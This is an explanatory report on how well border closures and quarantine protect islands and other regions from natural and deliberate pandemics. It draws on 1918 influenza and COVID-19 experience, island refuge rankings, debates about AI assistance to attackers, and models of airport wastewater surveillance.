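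Influenza was sometimes deadly even when it reached a place late. *Pacific islands which escaped the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic* (Shanks and Brundage, 2012) compares islands that avoided the pandemic but caught influenza later. Influenza killed very few people in American Samoa and New Caledonia, which were established colonial outposts, but more than 3 per cent of the population on the far more isolated islands of Niue, Rotuma, Jaluit and Yule. The paper concludes that people with less previous exposure to influenza were at greater risk. The isolation that keeps a disease out can therefore leave people more vulnerable when it arrives, unless they have a vaccine by then.

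Some places on the American mainland also escaped for a time. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) identifies eight Alaskan communities that avoided the territory's first wave, including Fairbanks, which had about 3,500 people. They restricted travel or quarantined travellers, and armed guards manned quarantine stations on the trails. Sled roads, trails and railways linked these communities to infected towns, but a lack of snow that autumn had reduced travel. At Cape Nome, a health officer released the passengers of the season's last steamship after three days because none had symptoms. Deaths began less than two weeks later, and influenza killed 8.5 per cent of the community, against an average of 3.7 per cent across the territory.

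*Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006) calls this approach "protective sequestration". A healthy community forbids its members to leave, keeps visitors out and quarantines anyone it has to admit. The naval base on Yerba Buena Island in San Francisco Bay and the mining town of Gunnison, Colorado, both did this and recorded no cases while the measures lasted. Both had several weeks' warning as influenza moved west.

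Markel and colleagues chose their six communities because they had escaped the pandemic, so the study cannot show how many others closed themselves off and still failed. One of the six, the village of Fletcher in Vermont, seems to have escaped because it was remote and lucky. Markel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove closure saved any of the six, though they consider the case for Yerba Buena the strongest. According to *Back to the Future*, a review of the lessons of 1918, most countries that quarantined ships did so too late or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms.

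### From ships to aircraft

Port officials in 1918 had some advantages that airport staff lack. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, by a World Health Organization writing group, notes that many ships had been at sea long enough for infection on board to die out. Officials could also make a ship anchor offshore to keep its passengers away from people on land.

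Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024), in *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, modelled how long an infection lasts on a ship with 100 susceptible people. They used a hypothetical respiratory virus with incubation and infectious periods of five days each. If it spread very easily on board, with an R of 8, it almost always survived a voyage of up to 33 days. On longer voyages its chance of reaching port fell rapidly, because the virus ran out of people to infect.

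By 1918, steamships had removed much of the protection that long voyages gave. In the early 1850s, the trip from Panama to San Francisco took a median of 63 days under sail but 20 by steam, and steamships carried more passengers. The *Talune* still had influenza on board after calling at several islands. Long voyages therefore explain only part of the success in 1918. The small number of ships probably mattered more, because it let officials watch everyone on board for a week.

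Air travel makes it harder for isolated places to keep a pandemic out, because a person can now catch a disease and land on an island the same day. By 2009, commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* describes timely quarantine as unrealistic for most of them because of these flights.

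Pitcairn, which has no airport, kept its borders mostly closed from March 2020 to April 2022, according to *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands*. The few people who travelled there had to quarantine before departure, at sea and again on arrival, and take tests before and after the voyage.

Ryu and colleagues thought complete closure was probably unfeasible even for isolated islands, because they import food and medicines. McLeod and colleagues suggested that crews could stay on board while local workers unload the cargo under close health surveillance. A government can ground passenger flights and keep freight moving in this way, but its border controls then also depend on dockworkers and pilots.

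### The island refuge rankings

The places with the best chance of escape are often too small to help the rest of the world much. Tuvalu had the best odds in the Pacific study, but its population of about 10,000 could not rebuild an industrial society. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) therefore considered only sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. It compared 20 of them on nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. The others, including Japan and Malta, scored well below these three.

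According to a University of Otago statement, Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs. Wilson compared preparing such a refuge to buying insurance, since a country hopes never to use it but must arrange it in advance.

Boyd and Wilson extended the ranking in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021). They combined 14 global indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

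These scores do not measure the chance of keeping a disease out. Ample food would help Australians survive a long closure, but it would not stop an infected traveller at Sydney airport. Australia also receives far more travellers than Iceland or New Zealand, which lowers its chance of escaping a pandemic. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged that their first ranking did not examine how quickly each country could close its borders, a factor that could outweigh all the others. They also left open whether a large island within a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, would make a better refuge than the whole country.

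The order depends on the choice and weighting of criteria, which Boyd and Wilson said needed further research. More weight on food production favours Australia, while more weight on having few visitors favours smaller and poorer islands. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) used criteria chosen for a different disaster, and the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu joined the leading group. Australia and New Zealand led both pandemic rankings, but this is weak confirmation because the same researchers produced both.

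COVID-19 partly tested the ranking. Baum and Adams (2022), in *Pandemic Refuges*, compiled figures for its ten highest-rated islands up to 18 January 2022. Estimated deaths per 100,000 people were low in the top three, at about 1 in New Zealand, 11 in Australia and 18 in Iceland, compared with 299 in the United States. But Trinidad and Tobago, also in the top ten, had an estimated rate of 340, so a high rating did not guarantee few deaths. Iceland kept deaths low without excluding the virus, as it had reported almost 14,000 cases per 100,000 people.

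*Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* offers some evidence against the view that islands can keep a pandemic out. It compared islands that closed their borders with similar places that had not, and found no significant fall in the rate of new cases after the closures. But this is a poor test of whether closures can keep a virus out, because an island that closed before its first case and stayed at zero would show no fall either.

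### Refuges with land borders

Baum and Adams define a pandemic refuge as a place that avoids significant harm from a pandemic. They argue that it need not be an island or avoid all contact with the disease. A "closed" refuge has no interaction with the outside world, while an "open" one continues some trade and travel and contains any outbreaks that result. Their two examples, China and Western Australia, were open refuges.

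COVID-19 began in China, which has land borders with 14 countries. China kept reported deaths below one per 100,000 people until January 2022 through mass testing, lockdowns and quarantine for arrivals. When two people who had crossed illegally from Myanmar brought the virus back, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents. Some outside observers doubted China's death count, but Baum and Adams thought under-reporting did not change the overall conclusion.

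Western Australia covers the western third of the country and has few people and a long tradition of strict quarantine. By mid-January 2022 it had reported 49 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, while New South Wales had reported about 8,000. Western Australia kept exporting iron ore throughout, and mining makes up nearly half of its economy, so excluding visitors was easier for it than for a place that depends on tourism.

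The escape formula can include this kind of refuge if p means the chance that an infected arrival starts an outbreak the authorities cannot stop. If ten infected people get in and p is 0.3, the chance of escape is 5 per cent. If health workers can stop nine in ten of those outbreaks, p falls to 0.03 and the chance of escape rises to 74 per cent. Good contact tracing can therefore make up for a tenfold increase in infected arrivals, which is how a country as large and connected as China could succeed for two years.

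This protection weakens as a disease becomes more transmissible, because each outbreak grows faster and is harder to stop. Baum and Adams give examples from the Omicron wave in a postscript from April 2022. Cases rose in Western Australia after it slightly relaxed its border rules, shortly before it reopened on 2 March. By then most residents were vaccinated, so the state had kept the virus out for long enough to benefit. Hong Kong had a large and deadly outbreak, and Shanghai went into a lockdown so strict that food ran short. Baum and Adams conclude that an open refuge might not be viable against a disease as infectious as Omicron.

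Baum and Adams also expect a deadlier disease to make people more willing to accept the burdens of isolation. But such a disease could make a refuge more likely to fail if it got in and disabled the people who run it. They chose China and Western Australia for their very low case rates, so the two examples show that such a refuge is possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

### When closure would be justified

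Complete border closure does so much harm that even its supporters would reserve it for a few diseases. In *Border closure for island nations?*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson (2020) reviewed lists of priority diseases, possible biological weapons and diseases that countries must assess for reporting to the World Health Organization. They asked whether each could spread between people on an island, whether existing measures could control it and how many infected people would die.

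Most of the diseases would never require closure. The commentary identified four exceptions:

- a new influenza about as severe as that of 1918, or worse
- smallpox
- an unknown natural disease that spreads through the air between people
- an unknown disease that people had engineered

All four could combine easy spread with a high death rate and be hard to contain. The commentary did not set exact thresholds but urged health officials to work them out in advance for each island.

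The International Health Regulations do not clearly forbid a country from closing its border. A country that refuses entry to travellers for more than 24 hours must give the World Health Organization its public health reasons and scientific evidence. Boyd, Baker and Wilson read this as permitting closure when the reasons are compelling.

Three of the leading advocates of island closure were finishing their commentary when COVID-19 began to spread. Based on an early estimate that about 1 per cent of cases were fatal, they wrote that full closure probably did not seem justified, though restrictions on travel from affected countries might be. Yet New Zealand's later success in keeping the virus out became one of the best arguments for island closure.

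With any new disease, a government needs data from the first outbreaks to know whether closing the border is worthwhile, but infected people may be arriving while it waits. New Zealand's pandemic plan notes that officials can relax strict measures later but may lose the chance to tighten weak ones. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, warned that even well-organised island governments should expect a fairly high chance of closing their borders too late.

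The escape formula counts only infected people who try to enter after the border closes. If five others arrived earlier, and each had a probability p of 0.3 of starting an outbreak, the chance that none of them would do so is 0.7^5, or 17 per cent. A closure that would otherwise have given the island a 74 per cent chance of escape then gives it only 12 per cent.

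## The view that a deliberate attack would get past borders

Natural outbreaks usually begin in one place, and people there fall ill soon enough for other countries to react. A deliberate attack might give governments neither advantage. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument most fully. One of its four authors is Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the biosecurity group SecureBio.

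They begin with COVID-19, which travel bans, lockdowns and contact tracing slowed but did not stop, although it began in a single city. Even China's controls eventually failed against the Omicron variant, which infected about a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of being sequenced. The United States aims to have vaccines widely available 130 days after sequencing a new pathogen, which would have been too late. A less contagious disease could also escape, because it might spread unchecked in countries with few resources and evolve there until it could get past better defences.

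This is good evidence that border measures cannot protect the whole world. It is weaker evidence against the claim, made by supporters of island closure, that a particular country could stay free of infection. Gopal and colleagues do not model border closure. Their case against relying on it comes from two scenarios.

### Wildfire: a disease that frightens people away from work

In a "wildfire" pandemic, a lethal and highly contagious disease stops essential work. People can stay at home only while others provide food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of those workers die or refuse to go in, households run short, people go out for supplies, and the disease spreads faster. Gopal and colleagues think this could happen even while cases were falling, because workers would decide whether to go in based on the danger they perceived.

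They define a wildfire disease as one with an R above 5.5 and a death rate above 20 per cent of cases. The first figure is the upper end of their main estimate for Omicron. The second is closer to a guess, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the real figure. They assumed that a collapse would take a disease at least twice as deadly as SARS, because most healthcare workers still did their jobs during that outbreak. SARS killed about 10 per cent of patients, and some families urged nurses to stay at home.

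The assumption that infected travellers come from one source does not hold in the wildfire scenario. Suppose a disease starts in five countries at once, with equal numbers of infections and equal travel from each, and infections double every five days. A government stops 99 per cent of travel from the country where doctors first identified the disease. If all infected travellers came from there, the delay formula would give 33 days. Because travel from the other four countries continues, infected arrivals fall by only about a fifth and the delay is less than two days. Applying the same restriction to travel from four of the five countries gives a delay of 11 days.

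Restricting travel from everywhere restores the full 33-day delay. But five outbreaks of a given size contain five times as many infections as one, so the epidemic starts about 12 days ahead. Several sources therefore weaken bans on named countries much more than they weaken a general closure.

Fear of the disease could make a closed border harder or easier to maintain. Quarantine staff and dockworkers might stay at home, but so would many travellers, and Gopal and colleagues expect most international trade to stop. They propose giving essential workers highly protective breathing equipment while everyone else stays at home until the country has eradicated the disease. A country that managed this would still need border controls to keep the disease from coming back.

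### Stealth: a disease that spreads before anyone falls ill

In a "stealth" pandemic, the infection causes mild symptoms or none at first and severe illness years later. Most people could catch it before anyone knew it was dangerous. It would not need to spread as easily as a wildfire disease, because nobody would be taking precautions.

A stealth pandemic would violate the assumption that early symptoms reveal an outbreak. In the influenza simulations by Cooper and colleagues, cities restricted travel once they had counted enough cases, but in a stealth pandemic doctors would have no cases to count. If infections doubled every five days without slowing, 100 infections would grow to equal the world's population in about 130 days. The delay formula would still hold, but no government would have a reason to restrict travel.

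Fever screening would find nobody, and a 14-day quarantine would release infected people who still felt well. A laboratory test could find them only if scientists already knew what to look for. Even then, Gopal and colleagues doubt that politicians would order costly measures while hospitals were empty and nobody had died. They propose monitoring sewage for unfamiliar genetic material that is becoming more common, which might reveal the spread early enough for border measures to help.

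### Esvelt's position in 2026

Esvelt (2026) argues in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* that defences that usually work against "blind evolution" will "fail miserably against a competent attacker". He is writing about vaccines and treatments, but the argument extends to travel rules, because governments publish them and an attacker can plan around them.

He supports it with the history of the Soviet weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of researchers and continued after the country signed the treaty banning such weapons. Its leaders accepted that one of their weapons would probably harm their own population too. This is evidence that a state might develop a weapon it could not control, but it doesn't show that a state would deliberately start a pandemic.

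Esvelt also discusses a researcher's death at a Siberian institute in autumn 2026, after which the authorities reportedly quarantined hospitals. He sees a "nontrivial chance" that an engineered pathogen was responsible, mainly because the authorities reacted so strictly, but he also lists inaccurate reporting and safety failures as possible explanations. The authorities had released no information about the pathogen, so the case adds little to the argument.

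The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, objects to arguing from scenarios in general. In her experience, people in biosecurity usually turn to "scenarios" when they have no evidence for their claims. Her objection is too harsh when the two scenarios are used to test a defence, since an engineer can ask whether a bridge would survive a flood that has never happened. But it is a fair warning against treating them as forecasts.

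### How likely such an attack is

Gopal and colleagues also estimated the annual chance of each kind of pandemic. All the estimates except those for natural pandemics depend on a condition that may never be met.

| Origin | Condition | Wildfire, chance per year | Stealth, chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | None | up to 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| Accident | A weapons programme is working on such a pathogen | 0.6–8.6% | 0.1–5.2% |
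| Deliberate release | A credible design is public | 1.4–22.2% | 0.3–13.4% |

At most one human disease in about 4,000 years has met the definition of wildfire, which puts the annual chance of a natural wildfire pandemic at no more than one in 4,000. The authors multiplied this by four to allow for climate change. They know of no stealth disease in humans or animals, so their estimate for a natural stealth pandemic is at least ten times lower.

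For deliberate release, they counted between one and four people in the past who had both the scientific training and a record of attempting mass murder or working towards it. They multiplied this by two to four, to include people who would train for the purpose if they thought it would work, and divided by 50 years to get 0.04 to 0.32 attempts a year. They then assumed that 70 per cent of attempts would infect someone, and that one infection would start a wildfire outbreak 50 to 99 per cent of the time.

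Each step is easy to follow, but the inputs are weak. If one such person appeared in 50 years, the true average over that period could plausibly be anything from almost none to more than five. The count covers people who tried to kill by any means, and none of them started a pandemic. Gopal and colleagues assume the 70 per cent success rate. They call it conservative because a contagious disease needs only a few initial infections, but they also note that terrorists have struggled to obtain and use biological agents. At a success rate of 7 per cent, the wildfire range falls to between 0.1 and 2.2 per cent a year.

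The estimates could also be too low. More people now have the relevant training, and the count leaves out people the police stopped without publicity and people who never tried because they saw no way to succeed.

The largest gap is that the authors do not estimate how likely a credible design is to become public. Their figures assume that one has, so they can't be turned into an overall chance of attack. In 2023 the authors judged that creating a new wildfire pathogen was beyond even a well-funded terrorist group, though they expected artificial intelligence to change this eventually.

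Their figures for accidents also matter for border policy because a laboratory accident, like a natural spillover, would normally start an outbreak in one place. If weapons programmes are working on such pathogens, a good part of the risk from engineered pandemics would therefore come from outbreaks with a single origin, as ordinary travel models assume. A stealth pathogen released by accident would still spread undetected.

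### What AI has added so far

In August 2026, *Science* published work on the first viruses with whole genomes designed by AI. According to Scientific American, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute made them with language models trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). They hoped to find new ways to kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Weber (2026), in *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus*, reports 16 new viruses.

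The experiment shows that an AI can write a complete genetic sequence that works as a virus, but not that it can do so for a virus that infects people. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the new viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to known ones and endanger only one species of bacteria. The developers left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* adds that one of the models did poorly when its developers tested it on proteins from human viruses.

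The developers chose that limit themselves, and the law did not require it. The researchers first released the work in September 2025, so it is also older than it looks. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how fast this ability is growing, and that early signs might come six months or a year before the full capability.

Kaelber (2026), a structural virologist at Rutgers University, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent new ones or replace the specialised supplies the work requires. As evidence of the trend, he cites the design of proteins that bind to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did in 2025, so a small team can now do what once took a large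 one. He also mentions five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that some people are interested, but not that any of them could have succeeded.

#### The trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on whether chatbots help beginners. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for the work of building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

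Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI got further through the work on average, and in a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the chance of success or raised it considerably. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

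So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and did not test people with more experience.

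The other problem is that the participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and several generations have followed. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite tests by SecureBio in which AI models beat experts at solving laboratory problems. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and expect beginners to get better at using AI. A null result for the 2025 models is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026.

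The models in the trial had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they made little measurable difference in the lab, so high test scores don't settle the question either. Only a new trial could show whether current models are as useful in the lab as their test scores suggest.

#### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

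In November, Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons, so judgements from before and after the change may not be comparable. Anthropic is also assessing its own products. Its assessments describe what a model could do without its main safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version has extra biology safeguards and that approved organisations can apply for the version without them.

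The difference between the thresholds matters for border controls. If AI mainly helps people reproduce known pathogens, officials would often know the incubation period at the outset and might already have a test, so they could set a sensible quarantine within days. With a new pathogen, they would have to work out the incubation period and develop a test during the outbreak. Kaelber thinks the best defence against AI-assisted attacks in the near term is the ability to counter known viruses.

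### Replies to the argument

Critics of the two scenarios doubt that one pathogen could have all the necessary traits. Claus Wilke, a scientist who has designed viruses by computer, argues that more lethal viruses generally spread less easily (his essay is excerpted at length in Belshaw 2026, *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*). He sees no reason to think AI could escape this trade-off without long and expensive experiments, and is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions is not a concern for at least a few decades. He thinks COVID-19 was close to the worst case, because it was mild enough for many people to ignore.

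The natural record partly supports Wilke. Gopal and colleagues found at most one wildfire disease in 4,000 years and no stealth disease. But that one possible exception suggests the trade-off doesn't always hold, and what people could design may differ from what evolution has produced. Wilke bases his forecast of several decades on his expertise, not on a study. He also lists spread without symptoms among the traits that made COVID-19 so damaging, and a stealth pandemic would be an extreme form of such spread.

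Another reply is that attackers may fail, or may manage to start an outbreak in only one place. There is evidence that they may fail, since past groups with money and intent have failed to cause mass death with biological weapons, and nobody is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. Better tools could make that history a poor guide to future attempts. An outbreak in only one place is plausible because a small group would struggle to act in several countries at once, but there are no past cases to check this against. A deliberate wildfire outbreak that began in one place would look much like a natural one to border officials.

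The last reply is that borders could still protect places far from where the outbreak began. For a disease with visible symptoms, this reply has the most evidence, including the Pacific quarantines of 1918–19 and the islands that kept COVID-19 out. Starting in several places would spread a wildfire disease around the world sooner, but would barely change how many people eventually caught it. About as many infected people would therefore try to reach a remote island, provided the island closed in time.

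The escape formula gives rough odds. One infected arrival would start an outbreak about 82 per cent of the time if R is 5.5 and spread is fairly even. An island that would otherwise receive 100 infected travellers, but lets through one in 1,000, would have a 92 per cent chance of escaping an outbreak. A country that would otherwise receive 10,000, but lets through one in 10,000, would have a 44 per cent chance. These figures assume that quarantine works as well against a wildfire disease as against a milder one, which nobody has tested.

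None of this evidence applies to a stealth disease, which would spread before anyone knew it was dangerous. Every successful border closure on record kept out a disease already known to be dangerous. If an island's government saw no reason to close the border, it would keep admitting infected visitors.

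## Whether the warning comes early enough

Border controls can stop only people who have not yet crossed the border. How many infected people cross before a government acts depends on how long the disease has spread unnoticed, and the three views differ on how long that will be. Supporters of island closure count on hearing of an outbreak while few infected people have travelled. People who think restrictions only buy time expect some infected travellers to have left already, and those who fear a deliberate attack expect the warning to come far too late or not at all.

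### Travellers who have already left

Take a city where one person in 1,000 flies abroad each day and infections double every five days. Doctors notice the outbreak when 1,000 people are infected. About one infected person flies out that day. Five days earlier the rate was one every two days, and five days before that it was one every four. Adding up all the days since the outbreak began gives

m × I × T / ln 2,

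where m is the share of people who fly each day, I is the number infected when doctors notice, and T is the doubling time. For this city the total is about 7 infected travellers, half of whom left in the last five days.

If doctors need another three weeks, infections double 4.2 more times and the total rises to about 130. The table shows the chance that none of these travellers starts an outbreak in a given country. It assumes that each infected arrival has a 30 per cent chance of starting one, and that the country admits nobody once doctors raise the alarm.

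| Share of the city's travellers who go to the country | Alarm at 1,000 infections | Alarm three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 67% |
| 5% | 90% | 14% |
| 20% | 65% | under 1% |

A late warning does the most harm to countries that receive the most travellers. After three more weeks of undetected spread, a remote island that receives 1 per cent of travellers still has a two-in-three chance of keeping the disease out, while a travel hub that receives 20 per cent has almost no chance.

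Fewer infected travellers may have left by the time a fast-spreading disease is discovered, because the outbreak is younger. If infections double every 2.5 days, only about 4 have left when the city reaches 1,000 infections. But each further day of delay does more harm, and after another three weeks the total is about 1,200.

The disease itself often delays the alarm. If severe symptoms appear ten days later than in an otherwise similar disease, hospitals see the first cluster about ten days later, and four times as many infected travellers have left by then. Based on Chinazzi and colleagues' estimate, when Wuhan's travel ban began, Wuhan had more than 100 times as many infections as this city.

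### Outbreaks in several places

Now suppose the disease starts in five such cities at once. Doctors see only their own hospital's patients, so in each city they still notice the outbreak at about 1,000 local infections. By then 36 infected travellers have left the five cities, compared with 7 from one city, which amounts to the same 12-day head start as in the wildfire scenario.

If the warning comes late, health workers have to trace contacts in every place with a known outbreak while searching for others. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) argued that enough simultaneous outbreaks could defeat even the strictest lockdowns. To address late warnings, he proposed sequencing all the genetic material in samples, which he wrote "can reliably detect all exponentially spreading biological threats".

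### What should trigger a closure

A government that wants to act early needs a trigger, an event it has agreed in advance to respond to by closing the border. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) compares triggers in a model of two communities of 10,000 people each, an exporter and an importer. The epidemic begins in the exporter, and people travel only from there to the importer.

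Infected people in the model are first latent and then infectious. Health workers detect some of the infectious cases, and those people pass the infection on less. Recent arrivals form a separate group that mixes with residents, so infections caused by travellers can be counted apart from those caused by residents. Quarantine in the model reduces the travellers' contacts. R is 1.5 in both communities. Chance decides much of the outcome because so few arrivals are infected, so Arino and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each trigger.

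The table shows the effect of a complete travel ban under different triggers.

| Trigger for the ban | Average day of the ban | Average share of the importer infected |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | – | 49.4% |
| 11 cases detected in the importer | not reported | about 40% or more |
| First case detected in the importer | day 73 | 13.3% |
| Estimated R in the exporter reaches 1 | day 34 | about 3% |
| First few cases detected in the exporter | within days | under 1% |

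These averages combine simulations in which an epidemic took hold with others in which almost nobody was infected. When R is 1.5, an epidemic that takes hold infects a little over half the population, however few travellers brought it in. An average of 13.3 per cent therefore implies that an epidemic took hold in just under a quarter of the simulations.

Waiting for a local case before banning travel worked badly because other infected travellers had usually arrived undetected by then. Even a ban after more than 60 detected cases at the source worked better than one after the first case at home. The choice of indicator at the source mattered much less. Arino and colleagues tried total cases, cases in the past week and an estimate of R, and found that bans imposed on the same day worked about equally well whichever indicator triggered them. The estimate of R needed at least 12 detected cases,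 so it could not trigger a ban in the first weeks.

Quarantine reduced infections substantially only if it prevented more than about 80 per cent of transmission from arrivals to residents and started when there had been few cases at the source. A quarantine that is too short, or that people often break, could easily prevent less than that. Testing arrivals made quarantine more effective. Domestic measures also mattered. With no travel ban, an average of 0.7 per cent of the importing population caught the disease when local R was 0.5, compared with 86.9 per cent when it was 3.

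Early triggers look more effective in the model than they would be in the real world. An R of 1.5 is low, and the exporter's epidemic did not peak until around day 210. If the interval between one infection and the next is fixed and stays the same, a disease with an R of 3 grows 2.7 times as fast, so the point reached on day 73 would come on roughly day 27. The ban in the model also takes effect immediately and has no exemptions, and there is only one source.

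The most generous assumption is that health workers recognise the disease from its first detected case. The first patients may seem to have influenza or ordinary pneumonia, so the reduction of more than 98 per cent is a best case. In a stealth pandemic, none of these triggers would lead a government to close the border. The ranking of the triggers is more believable than the percentages, because in almost any epidemic infected people will travel before doctors find a local case.

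### Testing travellers and wastewater

A trigger based on foreign cases works only if the source country finds its cases and is willing to report them. The destination country can also look for cases itself by testing arriving passengers and the wastewater from their aircraft.

PCR is quick and cheap, but it finds only the pathogens that a laboratory has chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a new virus. Hybrid capture falls between the two, using probes to pick out material from a long list of known pathogens. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), a review of American programmes, found that most rely on PCR. Full metagenomic sequencing costs more and typically takes at least several days. If infections double every five days, the number of infected travellers doubles during a five-day wait for results.

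The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a programme that collects anonymous nasal swabs from volunteer travellers at several international airports. It also samples wastewater, either from single aircraft or from the point where an airport pools it. In January, CDC (2026) announced that more than a million travellers had taken part and over 2,600 aircraft samples had been analysed. The programme reported a new branch of H3N2 influenza, subclade K, seven days before anyone else published a sequence of it.

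The evidence from aircraft wastewater is encouraging but limited. In *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot*, Wade, Ruskey and colleagues (2026) tested 424 samples from flights between one British and one American airport, and the American laboratory had PCR results within 48 hours. They found the COVID-19 variant XEC on flights from Britain four weeks before finding it on flights from the United States, which fits the variant's spread from Europe. But a patient in the United States had tested positive two months before the first detection on a flight, so the monitoring didn't give the country early warning. The comparison also relies on only 79 sequenced samples.

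Airport wastewater testing detected Omicron at least as early as clinical testing did in France, Germany, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Swift Realisation of Wastewater-Based SARS-CoV-2 Surveillance for Aircraft and Airports*. But laboratories already knew how to test for the COVID-19 virus. *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* describes the evidence on other pathogens from aircraft and airports as limited.

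Airports can also sample the air. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 98.3 per cent of air samples contained the COVID-19 virus and 17.2 per cent contained influenza A. The influenza results rose and fell with passengers' nasal swab results, but the COVID-19 results did not. Detecting a virus in nearly every sample reveals little about whether infections are rising.

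#### How much earlier the warning could come

*Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* (St-Onge, Davis and colleagues, 2025) simulated wastewater testing at 20 large airports using GLEAM, the model Chinazzi and colleagues had used to study the Wuhan travel ban. The simulation assumed that each infected person infected two others on average (R = 2). It also assumed that each passenger with a detectable infection on an international flight to one of these airports had a 16 per cent chance of causing a positive result, which is roughly the chance if half of all incoming international flights were tested.

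The average time to the first detection was 14 days for an outbreak that began in Geneva and 67 days for one that began in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Fewer people fly from Kalemie, and in some places the disease had to spread to a better-connected city before it reached a tested flight. But the number of infected people who had already gone abroad was typically a few dozen, wherever the outbreak began. That is between the 7 who leave before a prompt alarm in the earlier example and the 130 who leave before a late one.

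Testing more aircraft gives only limited extra warning. Doubling the chance of detection brings the alarm forward by only about one doubling time, because twice as many infected people would soon be travelling anyway. If there are five outbreaks in different places, together they send out infected travellers five times as fast as one, so a network that tests flights from all of them should find the disease sooner. Doctors who see only local patients would not find it any sooner.

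Aircraft wastewater can also give a warning well before hospitals could. *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* (Reddy, Tsui and colleagues, 2026) compared testing aircraft wastewater with testing intensive care patients in England and Wales. For a disease like COVID-19, testing wastewater from a quarter to a half of aircraft gave a warning 22 to 26 days earlier, when there were 22 to 43 times fewer cases. This is roughly the gap between the two alarms in the example. A government that waits for its first patient in intensive care could gain three weeks, though one that already acts on foreign reports would gain less.

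Both models concern a pathogen that laboratory tests can identify. St-Onge and colleagues modelled PCR tests for the COVID-19 virus, followed by sequencing to identify the variant. For an unknown virus, someone would also have to notice an unfamiliar sequence and work out that it was dangerous.

### What earlier detection costs

The cost of metagenomic sequencing depends on how rare the virus is in the sample. The table gives estimates for two proposed American programmes and for single wastewater samples.

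| Method | Share of people infected at detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | under 0.015% of air travellers | $44 million a year |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports | under 0.04% of air travellers | $10 million a year |
| One sample of city wastewater | 0.1% | about $1,000 of sequencing |
| One sample of pooled aircraft wastewater | 0.1% | about $75 of sequencing |

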